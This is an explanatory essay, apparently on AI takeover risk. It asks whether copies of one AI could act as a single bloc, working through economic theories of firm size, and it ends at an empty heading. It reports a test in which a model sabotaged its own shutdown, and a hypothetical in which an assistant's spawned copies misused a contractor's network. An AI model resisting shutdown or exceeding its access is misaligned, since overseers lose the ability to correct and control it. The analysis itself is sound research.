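# Coordination costs and the maximum size of a group of identical AI agents

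## Why would copies of one AI be expected to act as one, and what might stop them?

Coordination costs are the resources a group spends on communicating, deciding and reconciling work, even when all its members want the same thing. Every large human organisation has them, along with rivalry, shirking and mistrust among people who want different things. A group of copies of one AI model might avoid the rivalry and mistrust, and it is an open question whether anything would then limit its size. The answer affects how many independent powers a world full of AI systems would contain.

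An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Anyone who has the file can run it many times at once on many computers, and each running instance is a copy. Copies share the weights, and therefore the skills, general knowledge and habits of character that training produced. They do not share a context, which is the information available to a copy at a given moment, such as its instructions, messages and notes. If one copy finds something in a hospital's records, another copy working on a tax return will not have that information unless somebody passes it on.

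*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on who answers for the acts of AI systems, describes a household assistant in 2030 that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. Three months later the FBI calls, because some agent in the swarm has been using a defence contractor's network. Counting the hardware doesn't settle whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, since a single conversation can move between chips in data centres on different continents. "Copy" can also mean several things, because an operator can duplicate the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. In *The Pando Problem*, named after a clonal aspen that looks like a forest of some 47,000 trees, Jan Kulveit traces part of the confusion to assumptions about individuality that people carry over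 from human life.

### What "identical" can mean

Copies can share values, information or a situation without sharing the other two. A copy's *values* are what it is trying to bring about. Its *information* is what it knows, including what it has read in the last minute. Its *situation* covers its task, its tools and permissions, and its distance from the other copies. Two copies that have read the same messages still differ in situation if only one can move money out of a company's account.

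Copies that matched in all of these respects would hardly need to communicate, since each could predict the others by asking what it would do itself. They would also make a poor team, because all seventeen would test the same router. Seventeen copies are worth more than one largely because they look at different things, and once they do, they no longer have the same information. The same fact comes up in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to count the minds in a language model. It defends the view that character resides in the model and shows itself across many instances, and treats it as a difficulty that instances with one character can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time.

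Copies of an AI with the same weights can still have different goals if those goals refer to whoever holds them. Arbel and colleagues call such goals "indexical", a term from philosophy. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, does not count the goal as met when a friend reaches the top. Similarly, if each of seventeen copies wants "my project" to succeed, they have seventeen different goals described in the same words, and they may well fight over the computing budget. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difference with two versions of a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. In the first, Betty cares nothing for Anna, so punishing Anna does not deter Betty. In the second, each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, so Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes. The twins have the same genes in both versions, but the law should treat them as two agents in the first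 and as one in the second.

It is unclear which version fits present AI systems. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. This inference is loose, because the added sentence also made the shutdown sound final, and the models might have reacted to that alone.

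In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software that reproduces a particular human brain and can run in any number of copies. He contrasted copies that each care about their own survival with copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and called a group of the second kind a superorganism. In his example, a first strike would destroy the enemy in a war, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could soon use a saved state to replace the members it lost, so it might accept the losses.

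Shulman also saw that copies might change their values as their experiences diverged. He proposed deleting each copy after a short period of work and starting a fresh one from the same saved state. This keeps loyalties fixed, but whatever the deleted copy learned is lost unless someone has recorded it or saved a new state. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on such short-lived copies could therefore greatly reduce innovation, and that copies which adapt to different tasks may have no easy way to merge afterwards. He also doubted that a large mind's values sit in a small, separate file that can be easily duplicated.

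From here on, however, we assume that all of this goes as well as it could. Every copy wants the same state of the world, does not care which copy brings it about, and keeps wanting it however long it runs. This assumption is generous, and it means that disloyalty cannot explain any limit on size that remains.

### The argument that one AI could run everything

Economists already distinguish the organisational problems that fully shared values would solve from those that would remain. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) sorts failures into those that occur because people do not want to act in the organisation's interest and those that occur because they lack the information to do so. The first kind produces incentive costs, which include monitoring, bargaining, cheating and precautions against cheating. For example, a sales team might hide bad news to protect its bonus. The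 second kind produces coordination costs, such as when two honest teams spend a month fixing the same fault. Some authors use "coordination costs" for both kinds, which has caused some misunderstanding.

Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) uses the phrase in the wide sense. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Dai starts from the fact that large firms have an advantage in many industries. They spread fixed costs over more output, and some products become more useful as more people use them. Mergers between monopolies bring a further gain, because the merged firm can set its internal prices at the cost of production.

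A simple example shows how large that last gain can be. One monopoly makes a part at no cost and sells it to another, which turns it into a finished product at no further cost. Customers buy 12 − *p* units at price *p*. The maker's most profitable price for the part is 6. The second firm then charges 9 and sells 3 units, and the two firms earn 27 in total. A merged firm would pass the part along free, charge 6, sell 6 units and earn 36, leaving both customers and owners better off.

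If size pays so well, something must stop firms from growing. Dai's answer is that coordination costs among humans rise faster than the number of people involved, until they cancel the gains, and the firm settles at some finite size. Now replace the staff with AGIs that all want what the chief executive wants. Almost all of the internal costs that arise from differing values disappear. Dai names these:

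- the political manoeuvring inside management hierarchies that the book *Moral Mazes* made notorious;
- trades that fail because one side knows more than the other, as when buyers who fear a "lemon" will not pay a fair price for a sound used car;
- principal-agent problems, in which a person who is supposed to act for someone else serves his own ends;
- monitoring and auditing;
- costly signalling, meaning effort that goes into proving one's quality or loyalty;
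- poor equilibria in general, where everyone would gain from a joint change of course and nobody gains from changing alone.

Without these costs, firms could grow much bigger. Dai went further and wrote that, considering only economic efficiency, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. Some countries might foresee this, put all their productive resources under one AGI, and outcompete countries that didn't. A commenter on the post noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made much the same point in his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that the parts of an AI system, unlike employees, need not have preferences that differ from the whole system's.

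A group of *n* members has gains from size, *B*(*n*), incentive costs, *I*(*n*), and coordination costs in the narrow sense, *C*(*n*). Growth is worthwhile as long as one more member adds more to *B* than to *I* + *C*. Under Dai's argument, *I* falls close to zero but *C* does not change. If each new member always adds more to *B* than to *C*, the group has no natural size limit. If *C* eventually grows faster than *B*, there is a limit, though it may be far beyond the size of any human firm. The conclusion that one AI should run everything therefore also requires *C* to stay small, and the original post gives no argument for this.

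### What would remain

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was preparing a summary of the post for a newsletter, pointed out this gap in the comments. He found the argument compelling for human-level AGI loyal to particular people, but thought that information asymmetry would remain even without principal-agent problems. Dai first took him to mean the economists' "asymmetric information", where people with different values have reason to conceal what they know. For example, a monopolist cannot find out what each buyer would pay, because any buyer who told the truth would face a higher price. Copies with the same values can ask each other and expect an honest reply.

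Shah meant more simply that different copies would have seen different things, and that sharing this information takes effort even when everyone is honest. Different parts of the system would also be good at different things. In his own experience of large companies, he had not felt at odds with the firm's aims, but he had found its plan, so far as it had one, extremely large, complex and hard to understand. He suggested that working without understanding the whole plan might be most efficient even for perfectly loyal agents, because explaining all of it to everyone would take too much effort.

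Dai suggested calling the costs Shah had in mind "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences", and argued that they would not prevent a single AGI from being the most efficient owner of everything. A firm with loyal staff could let each division run like a separate company, under a chief executive who "looks for rare chances to gain value by coordinating division activities", a design Dai took from Hanson. Such a merged firm does at least as well as its parts did separately, since it can always imitate them, and occasionally it does better. Shah replied that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the merged firm would lose a test of which divisions work. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it ran at a loss. By the end, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than other coordination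 costs.

Dai was the less certain of the two, because Hanson had written in a reply to Shulman that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Hanson had also written that many other factors influence coordination, but Dai could not find a list of them and got no answer when he asked.

The divisions design is a good reply about efficiency, but it is weaker support for the idea that the copies would act as one. Divisions that run themselves and seldom hear from the centre can share a goal and still duplicate work or unknowingly spoil each other's plans. The owner of a conglomerate that sells shoes and insurance may accept this, but it matters much more in a negotiation or a war.

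In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a firm whose head could run every division directly instead of giving it autonomy. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learned through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or edits to the weights. Patel says the result would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

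If that is right, *C* nearly vanishes along with *I*. Patel gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly correct, and parts of his essay count against it. The central copy is expensive, and he thinks it could justify $100 billion a year in computing. A footnote suggests that AI firms may want to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into insight. That is hard to reconcile with perfect transmission of everything. He expects much larger firms, following the economist Ronald Coase's reasoning that firms grow as their internal costs fall, but he does not think a single giant firm is inevitable. A firm that grows too large may drift away from reality unless profits and losses in a market keep correcting it.

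### Why the size of the largest group matters

Dai's last step, from firms to countries, extends the argument from efficiency to power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, named the extreme case a singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be one. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. A good singleton could end arms races and other contests that no single participant can stop, but a bad one would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

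Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad. He wrote that all advanced cultures would together count as an agency, and constitute a singleton, if they came to hold the same fundamental goals. Copies with fully shared values would seem to meet that description from the start. But the definition also requires practical powers. A million copies with the same goals would not control their domain if they learned of a threat too late or responded to it in conflicting ways.

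Shah and Dai disagreed about how strongly events would push towards the extreme. Shah expected existing institutions to keep restraining companies, and worried mainly about governments escaping their citizens' control. Dai expected rivalry between countries to weaken these restraints. He recalled that many people in the West had supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might pull ahead, but admitted that the episode is also a warning against predicting the future from theory, as he was doing.

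Both forecasts depend on how *C* changes with the number of copies. A set of copies is a bloc if it acts as one party in dealing with others, and an effective actor if its members' actions fit together as if one decision-maker had chosen them. If coordination costs stay low at any scale, the bloc with the most computers can keep adding copies without losing unity, and a modest lead could grow into a singleton. If they rise steeply, even a bloc of perfectly loyal copies reaches a size at which the next copy adds more confusion than strength, and smaller rivals can still compete.

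## Which limits on the size of firms remain when everyone wants the same thing?

Economists' explanations of why firms stop growing were written with human employees in mind, and they usually combine problems caused by dishonesty with problems that honest employees would also face. We can separate these by assuming that every employee wants exactly what the owner wants, then checking whether the explanation still implies a limit on the firm's size.

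### Coase's stopping point

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, first asked why firms exist at all if market prices direct production so well. Inside a firm, a worker moves to another department because a manager orders it, regardless of price changes. Coase answered that using the market is costly because buyers have to discover prices, negotiate, and make a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to take orders within limits.

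To explain why one big firm does not carry out all production, Coase argued that a firm expands until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as using the open market or having another firm organise it. For example, suppose a carmaker spends $8 on searching and bargaining for each seat it buys, but could organise making the seat itself for $5. It will make its own seats. If it also starts making its own glass, tyres and radios, its managers have more to attend to, and organising the next part might cost $9. If searching and bargaining for that part still costs $8, the carmaker will buy it.

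Growth stops only if internal costs rise with size, and Coase gave three reasons why they might. Each extra transaction may be harder to organise than the one before. Managers may make more mistakes about where people and machines would be most useful. A large firm may also have to pay more for its staff, because some people would rather run a small business than a department in someone else's. Copies that do not care who is in charge would not need this extra pay. The first two problems, however, can arise even when everyone wants the same thing. Coase expected both to increase as a firm's activities spread over greater distances and became less alike, and as price changes became more likely.

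Ronald Coase thought that the telephone and telegraph would tend to make firms larger, because they made it cheaper to organise at a distance. But he added in a footnote that such inventions also make markets cheaper to use, and that firms would shrink if the telephone reduced that cost more than the cost of organising. AI could also make firms larger or smaller. *Cores and Seams*, a 2026 essay on AI and cryptocurrency, describes an agent that can either spawn a subagent to do a task or pay an outside service, and AI lowers the cost of both. A bloc of copies still has more reason to do tasks internally, because it has to guard against outsiders with other aims but not against its own members.

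### Messages that pass through many hands

Coase left open how fast internal costs rise. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, supplied a mechanism, which he called control loss. He took the idea from the psychologist F. C. Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one case eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat, although nobody had been trying to draw one.

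A large firm contains similar chains. A manager can deal directly with only a limited number of subordinates (the "span of control"), so a growing firm has to add levels. Orders travel down through every level, and reports travel back up. Let *s* be the span, *n* the number of levels, and *a* the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. The bottom level has *s*^(*n*−1) workers, and the firm's useful output is proportional to (*a* × *s*)^(*n*−1).

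A firm with five steps from top to bottom, where each manager supervises ten people, has 100,000 production workers. If *a* is 0.9, they produce as much as 59,049 perfectly directed workers would, so the firm wastes 41% of their labour. If *a* is 0.99, they produce as much as 95,099 would, and the firm wastes about 5%.

Output keeps growing with each new level as long as *a* × *s* is greater than one. The firm stops growing because each level multiplies its payroll by *s* but its output only by *a* × *s*. Suppose that a perfectly directed worker produces twice what he costs to employ and supervise. With *a* at 0.9, the most profitable firm has six steps and a million production workers, and a seventh step would make it lose money. With *a* at 0.99, the most profitable firm has 68 steps and 10^68 workers, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. If a perfectly directed worker produces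 only 10% more than he costs, the most profitable firm with *a* at 0.99 has nine steps and a billion workers. Control loss does limit size in this model, but a small change in *a* can move the limit from the size of a real company to a number too large to have any practical meaning.

How much of the loss comes from disobedience therefore matters a great deal. The formula represents all of the loss with a single fraction, *a*, but Williamson said that disobedience is only part of it. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote him as saying that control loss exists even when everyone's objectives are "perfectly consonant" and is worse when they are not. If disobedience causes half of a 10% loss at each level, copies would raise *a* from 0.9 to 0.95, and with the more generous profit margin the optimal firm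 size would grow from a million workers to ten trillion.

Disobedience may not put a hard limit on a firm's size even when its workers are people. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) modelled control loss as a problem of supervision and found that control loss limits a firm's size only if employees know when they are being watched. If they cannot tell, the height of the hierarchy imposes no limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result and cite a later mathematical refutation.

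The part of the loss that comes from honest mistakes also has more than one source. One is faulty memory, as with Bartlett's subjects, who misremembered what they had seen. Copies can forward a message word for word and attach the original order to every later one, so a copy five levels down can read what the top copy wrote. An error at one level then need not carry over to the next, and the multiplication in Williamson's formula no longer holds. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend the multiplication by arguing that an order garbled at one level is unlikely to be corrected at a lower one. This is reasonable for people passing orders down a chain, but much less so for agents that can check the original.

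Exact copying does not remove the other source, limited attention. Williamson assumed that the head of the firm was fully occupied before it expanded. To take in news from the new parts, he has to give up some detail about the old ones, and his instructions to each part become less detailed for the same reason. If a head office has time to read only one page in a thousand, it gains little from receiving all thousand without errors. Someone still has to choose or write the page it reads, and that page will leave out some information.

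Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn tried to show that even an honest and obedient organisation eventually loses control. Their simulation has one boss and one worker. The boss sends orders and requests for information, the worker does his best with both, and random errors slightly garble every message. A boss with a slightly wrong picture of the work asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers make the picture worse. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and permanently. It also collapsed in the other two when they ran for longer.

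This outcome depends on an assumption about how sharply the worker's answers get worse as the questions do. In an earlier version of the simulation, the quality of the answers fell in direct proportion to the quality of the questions, and control varied but never collapsed. This was judged unrealistic, so the relationship was raised to the power of 1.2, based on experiments in which people distorted messages more when the messages seemed less realistic to them. Copies might not share this habit. A boss who could sometimes inspect the work directly could also escape the spiral. The simulation is therefore better evidence that honest errors can compound than that they must.

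### Why not leave the divisions alone?

By 1985 Williamson no longer thought control loss explained the limit. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he asked why one large firm could not do everything a set of small firms does, and do it better. He had in mind a firm much like Dai's, with nearly independent divisions and a head office that steps in only where joint action brings a net gain, for instance by pooling the divisions' cash. He called this selective intervention. A firm run this way could keep merging with others on the same terms.

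The control-loss model leaves out this possibility because it treats the whole firm as managed from the top. Williamson made a similar objection to the economist Frank Knight, who had argued that no one could manage a business of unlimited size in an uncertain world. Williamson replied that a merger adds no uncertainty and that the firm can leave each decision at the level best placed to make it. *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?* (Foss, 2006) recounts his conclusion that a single firm would organise all economic activity if selective intervention worked.

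Williamson imagined a manufacturer that buys a supplier from its owner and keeps him on as manager. The manager still receives his division's profit, and the manufacturer promises to overrule him only when a change of plan would benefit them jointly. But he no longer owns the machines, so he has reason to run them hard and skip maintenance. The manufacturer also has reason to cheat, and it can do so through the price it sets for the division's parts or by charging the division a larger share of the firm's costs. Paying the manager a salary instead would reduce both temptations, but it would also reduce his drive to cut costs and invent. Other departments would ask for a share of the credit for anything valuable the division invented, and the manager would expect this.

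Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, says the obstacle is that senior managers cannot credibly promise to intervene in junior managers' work only when doing so would produce joint gains. Among copies that all want the same thing, such a promise needs no enforcement. A copy in charge of a factory will maintain machines it does not own, a copy at head office gains nothing by shifting costs onto the factory's accounts, and neither wants a promotion. Removing Williamson's main obstacle turns the old puzzle into an argument that a firm of copies has no maximum size.

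Williamson (1988) wrote in a footnote to *The Logic of Economic Organization* that contractual problems vanish if either opportunism (self-interest pursued with guile) or bounded rationality (the limited ability of people who are trying to be rational) is absent. Copies with the same values are not opportunistic towards each other. If this is right, the legal boundary of the firm matters little to them, because copies working for two separate companies could rely on each other's word as easily as copies working for one. But their rationality remains bounded, so they can still make many bad decisions even without contractual problems.

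One of Williamson's reasons for failure remains even when everyone wants the same thing. He described a "propensity to manage" that is partly selfish and partly well meant. Even well-meaning managers repeatedly overestimate how much complexity they can handle. Suppose a head office reviews 1,000 decisions a month and finds all 20 that it could improve, gaining $10,000 on each, or $200,000 in total. It also misjudges 5% of the other 980 and spoils those 49 decisions at a cost of $5,000 each, or $245,000 in total. The firm therefore loses $45,000 a month from these reviews, even though its head office is perfectly loyal.

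A head office that knew its own error rate could intervene less. Williamson compared this restraint to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. If the head office were cautious enough, it would do little harm and the firm could grow very large. But as with Dai's divisions, common ownership with so little intervention would not make the firm's parts act as one.

Klein prefers a different limit, which he takes from the economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises argued that planners need prices from real trade between owners to work out which use of a resource is worth most. A firm that owned every steel mill and every user of steel would have no outside price for steel. This problem does not depend on anyone's motives. Copies could trade with one another at internal prices, but it is unclear whether those prices would reflect as much information as market prices do. This is part of Friedrich Hayek's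 problem of how to use scattered knowledge.

### Shirking, bargaining and lobbying

Other well-known theories of the firm depend more heavily on conflicts of interest. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972) started from work in which nobody can separate out each person's contribution. If two people load a lorry together, the result does not show how hard each of them worked. Each is tempted to slack, so the firm appoints someone to watch. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) generalised the problem to anyone who acts on another's behalf. Their "agency costs" consist of the owner's spending on monitoring the manager, the manager's spending on reassuring the owner, and the losses that occur despite both.

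Shared values remove the temptation to slack, but some monitoring would continue, because a copy that never shirks can still misread a contract and someone has to catch the mistake. Mistakes are also harder to trace when the copies' contributions can't be separated. If forty loyal copies build a product that fails, their manager may not be able to tell which of them needs to work differently next time.

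In the property-rights theory of Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, contracts cannot cover every eventuality, so whoever owns an asset decides how to use it when something unforeseen happens. A supplier that does not own its factory may therefore invest too little in it, for fear that the owner will take most of the return. A merger protects whichever side becomes the owner but weakens the other side's reason to invest, so it is often best to keep the firms separate. This limit on firm size disappears among copies that don't care which of them receives the return.

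Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied influence costs, which arise when employees spend time lobbying for budgets and promotions, and when the firm distorts its own procedures to prevent this lobbying. Williamson (1985) gives similar examples, which he calls logrolling. Managers approve each other's projects as favours, or keep an unprofitable internal supplier going by replacing its machines one at a time, because closing it would eliminate their own jobs. Copies with shared values would have no motive for any of this.

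Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2004) provides weak evidence on how these costs compare in human firms. Canbäck tested four sources of inefficiency that Williamson had listed in an earlier book. Three mostly concern motivation (alienated staff, self-serving senior managers, and weak rewards), and the fourth is distorted communication. In 1998 data on 784 large American manufacturers, the four generally went with lower growth and profits, as predicted. The exception was the link between distorted communication and growth, which had the wrong sign and was not statistically significant.

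This could mean that communication matters less than motivation, but the measures are crude. Canbäck used the number of levels in a firm's hierarchy as a proxy for distorted communication, and research spending as a share of sales as a proxy for weak rewards. Williamson's 1967 model implies that firms with clearer communication can have more levels. A tall hierarchy may therefore indicate good communication, so we can't infer from the result how much of the problem copies would avoid.

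### How large should a team of identical workers be?

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), Becker and Murphy come closest to describing a group of copies, because they assume that all workers are intrinsically identical. Making the team's product requires a range of tasks, and the team's output is only as high as the output of its slowest task. Each of *n* workers takes 1/*n* of the tasks. As the team grows, each member handles fewer tasks and becomes better at them, because practice and training bring larger gains when a worker uses the same skill all day.

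Gross output per member is *B*(*H*, *n*), where *H* is general knowledge. The cost of combining the specialists, again per member, is *C*(*n*). Both rise with the size of the team, and net output per member is

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*).

The best team size is where another member would add as much to *C* as to *B*. If *C* did not rise with *n*, only the number of available workers would limit the team. Becker and Murphy include shirking and hold-ups in *C* as well as breakdowns in communication. Their *C* therefore combines incentive costs with coordination costs in the narrower sense, but the argument about copies depends on separating them.

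Suppose *B* is 100√*n* and *C* is *n*. The best team then has 2,500 members, each producing a net 2,500 units. If shared values removed three quarters of the cost, so that *C* was *n*/4, the best team would have 40,000 members. How the remaining cost grows matters even more than how large it is. If *C* were 50√*n*, net output per member would keep rising as the team grew, and the best team would include every available worker.

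Knowledge also increases the best team size in Becker and Murphy's model, which assumes that general knowledge makes specialised training more productive. In the example with *C* equal to *n*, doubling the gains from specialisation to 200√*n* would raise the best size from 2,500 members to 10,000. More capable copies might therefore form larger teams even if they were no better at communicating.

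Some of Becker and Murphy's examples of coordination costs involve no selfishness. Children's doctors would learn more about a disease if they specialised in it, but most do not, because parents often do not know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Historians who each specialised in a few years of history would have to keep consulting colleagues who studied the years before and after. Becker and Murphy also mention honeybees, which have much less conflict to manage within a colony than employees do. The bees' division of labour is less extensive in small colonies and responds to such things as the difficulty of communicating where food is.

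However, the best size of a team does not determine the largest size of a firm or a bloc. Becker and Murphy allow a team to extend across several firms, and one owner can also run several teams. In the first numerical example, a bloc with 5,000 copies would produce about 10.4 million units as one team, but 12.5 million as two teams of 2,500. It could keep adding teams as long as it had computers to run them, though nothing in the model makes the teams act together.

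Shared values affect the explanations as follows. Most of what remains comes from limited attention and from knowledge that only some members have.

| Explanation of why firms stop growing | Effect of shared values | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Coase: people prefer to run their own small firms | Removed | Nothing |
| Coase: management gets harder and mistakes more common | Untouched | Distance, variety and change still raise costs |
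| Williamson: control loss through a hierarchy | Reduced | Honest errors and limited attention at the top |
| Williamson: managers cannot promise to leave divisions alone | Removed | Nothing |
| Williamson: well-meaning managers interfere too much | Untouched | The centre still has to judge when to step in |
| Mises, as Klein applies him: no outside prices | Untouched | A firm that owns everything cannot compare uses by market price |
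| Alchian and Demsetz; Jensen and Meckling: monitoring and agency costs | Reduced | Checks for honest mistakes |
| Grossman, Hart and Moore: fear of losing the return on an investment | Removed | Nothing |
| Milgrom and Roberts: lobbying inside the firm | Removed | Nothing |
| Becker and Murphy: the cost of combining specialists | Reduced | Communication and the fitting together of work |

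## Can a single actor use knowledge that is scattered among its members?

Often only the people closest to a problem know the facts needed to solve it. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that this is the main economic problem a society faces. He was answering economists who thought a planning board could direct a whole economy. He agreed that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants. But those facts exist only as scattered and sometimes contradictory fragments in many people's heads.

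Although Hayek conceded that a board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, he was thinking of everyday facts, such as which machine is idle this week or who has surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. One of his examples is the shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for half-empty tramp steamers. A ministry could collect statistics on empty cargo space, but the totals would leave out where each ship is and what it can carry, which the shipper needs to know. Such facts also go out of date quickly, and some are hard to put into words, like an operator's feel for the quirks of one machine.

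For these reasons Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". That person still has to coordinate with everyone else, and prices let him do so while knowing very little. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and tin users economise without knowing which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads to people who don't know what caused it.

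Very little of Hayek's argument depends on selfishness. He does mention that only individuals know how much their own ends matter to them, and that they need inducements to do what is useful to others. Copies that share all their values have neither problem, but copies in different warehouses still know different things about what is on the shelves. Hayek also argued that even a single mind with all the data for a small economy would give each resource a numerical value, because it could not rework the whole plan at every small change.

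### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, turned Hayek's point into a question about the cost of transferring knowledge. They call knowledge "specific" if it is costly to transfer and "general" if it is cheap. Knowledge is transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying someone a physics textbook does not transfer the physics. Even a simple fact can be costly to transfer if nobody knows beforehand that it will matter. After a deal collapses, it may be obvious that one sentence about a customer's habits would have saved it, but to be sure of passing on that sentence in time, the sales office would have had to report everything it knew about all its customers.

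An organisation can therefore bring knowledge to the person who decides, or give the decision to the person who knows. Jensen and Meckling point out that designers of information systems have given the first method a great deal of attention, and that economists and management scholars have neglected the second. Its drawback in a human firm is that the person who knows may want something different from the chief executive. As a decision moves down the hierarchy, mistakes due to poor information become less costly, while conflicts of interest become more so. The best level is the one where the sum of the two costs is lowest. With invented figures, it might look like this:

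| Levels below the chief executive | Cost of poor information | Cost of conflicting aims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| 3 | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The human firm's total cost is lowest, at 60, when the decision is left two levels down. If everyone had the same aims, only the cost of poor information would count, and the decision would go down to the third level, at a cost of 25. It would not go further, because senior staff also have specific knowledge. The finance director knows how much the firm can borrow, just as a machine operator knows the machine.

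Copying makes it much easier to move decisions to where the knowledge is. A human chief executive who wants good decisions made in a distant warehouse has to find, train and trust a suitable person. A bloc can start a copy there with the same skills and aims as the copy at head office, and the new copy can read the warehouse's records. Each decision then uses local facts, although the arrangement looks like central control because the same character makes every decision. Shared values should therefore let a bloc delegate more than human firms can.

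However, no placement of copies helps when a decision needs facts from several places at once. Jensen and Meckling give the example of designing a new product, which requires what the marketing, manufacturing and research staff each know. A copy in the factory does not know what customers have been complaining about, and a copy in the sales office does not know which parts are difficult to make. At least one of them has to send the other a message and judge what to include.

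### Prices or quotas?

Even a planner with completely loyal subordinates has to choose what kind of message to send them. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) compared two kinds. The planner can name a quantity and tell the producer to make it as cheaply as possible, or name a price and tell the producer to keep going until the next unit would cost more than that. If the planner knew all the costs and benefits, both messages would produce the same result. The results differ when the producer will learn something about costs that the planner does not know.

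Suppose head office thinks it needs about 100 valves a day from one of its factories. At that output, one more valve is worth $10. Making it costs $8 on half of all days and $12 on the other half, and only the factory learns which kind of day it is. Each further valve costs 20 cents more than the one before. If head office orders 100 valves, it gets 100 every day, but if it offers $10 per valve, the factory makes 110 on cheap days and 90 on expensive ones.

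Which message is better depends on how quickly extra valves lose their value. If each one is worth 5 cents less than the last, ten extra valves on a cheap day cost $90 and are worth $97.50. On an expensive day, making ten fewer saves $110 and gives up valves worth $102.50. Sending the price is therefore better by $7.50 on both kinds of day. But if the valves have to match a fixed number of pumps, each extra valve might be worth a dollar less than the last. Ten extra would then cost $90 and be worth only $50, while making ten fewer would save $110 and give up valves worth $150. In that case, sending the price is worse by $40 on both kinds of day.

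Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices over quantities gives the same results:

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the cost of one more unit (4 in the example), *C*″ is the rate at which that cost rises with output (0.2), and *B*″ is the rate at which the value of one more unit changes with output (−0.05 in the first case and −1 in the second). Prices are better when *C*″ exceeds the size of *B*″, and quantities are better when it is smaller. Weitzman assumed that producers follow prices out of self-interest, but the calculation is the same for a copy that follows the rule because head office asked it to.

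Loyal copies can also use a richer message. Head office could send the factory the full schedule of what each further valve is worth and let it choose the best output. In the example, the schedule beats both simple messages, by $8 a day over the fixed order in the first case and by about $1.67 in the second. Weitzman left out such messages because they take a lot of work to draw up and are hard to understand, but copies may find this less of an obstacle. He also noted, however, that conditions would have changed by the time the planner had finished an ideal schedule. And if several factories make the same valve, the value of one more depends on how many the others are making that day, so the factories also have to hear from each other.

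Having many producers favours prices, provided that their costs vary independently. If ten factories share the valve order and each has its own cheap and expensive days, setting a price goes from $40 worse to $5 better in the case with the pumps. Changes in the factories' output partly cancel, so the total stays close to 100, and work shifts to whichever factories are cheap that day. If their costs all move together, having ten factories favours prices no more than having one. Weitzman expected costs to move together where units are alike and use similar technology, as would be the case in a bloc that built every factory to one design.

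Weitzman thought that quantities are a better signal than prices when activities have to fit together closely. When a large organisation runs short of a specialised ball bearing, it loses far more than the value of the missing bearings, because everything that needs them has to wait. He also observed that private firms almost never run themselves by setting internal prices and letting divisions maximise profit. Ford and General Motors had tried it in a limited way about ten years earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. The firms' experience is weaker evidence about copies, which have no reason to manipulate an internal price, but a shortage of bearings would still hold up their work.

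### Does AI answer Hayek?

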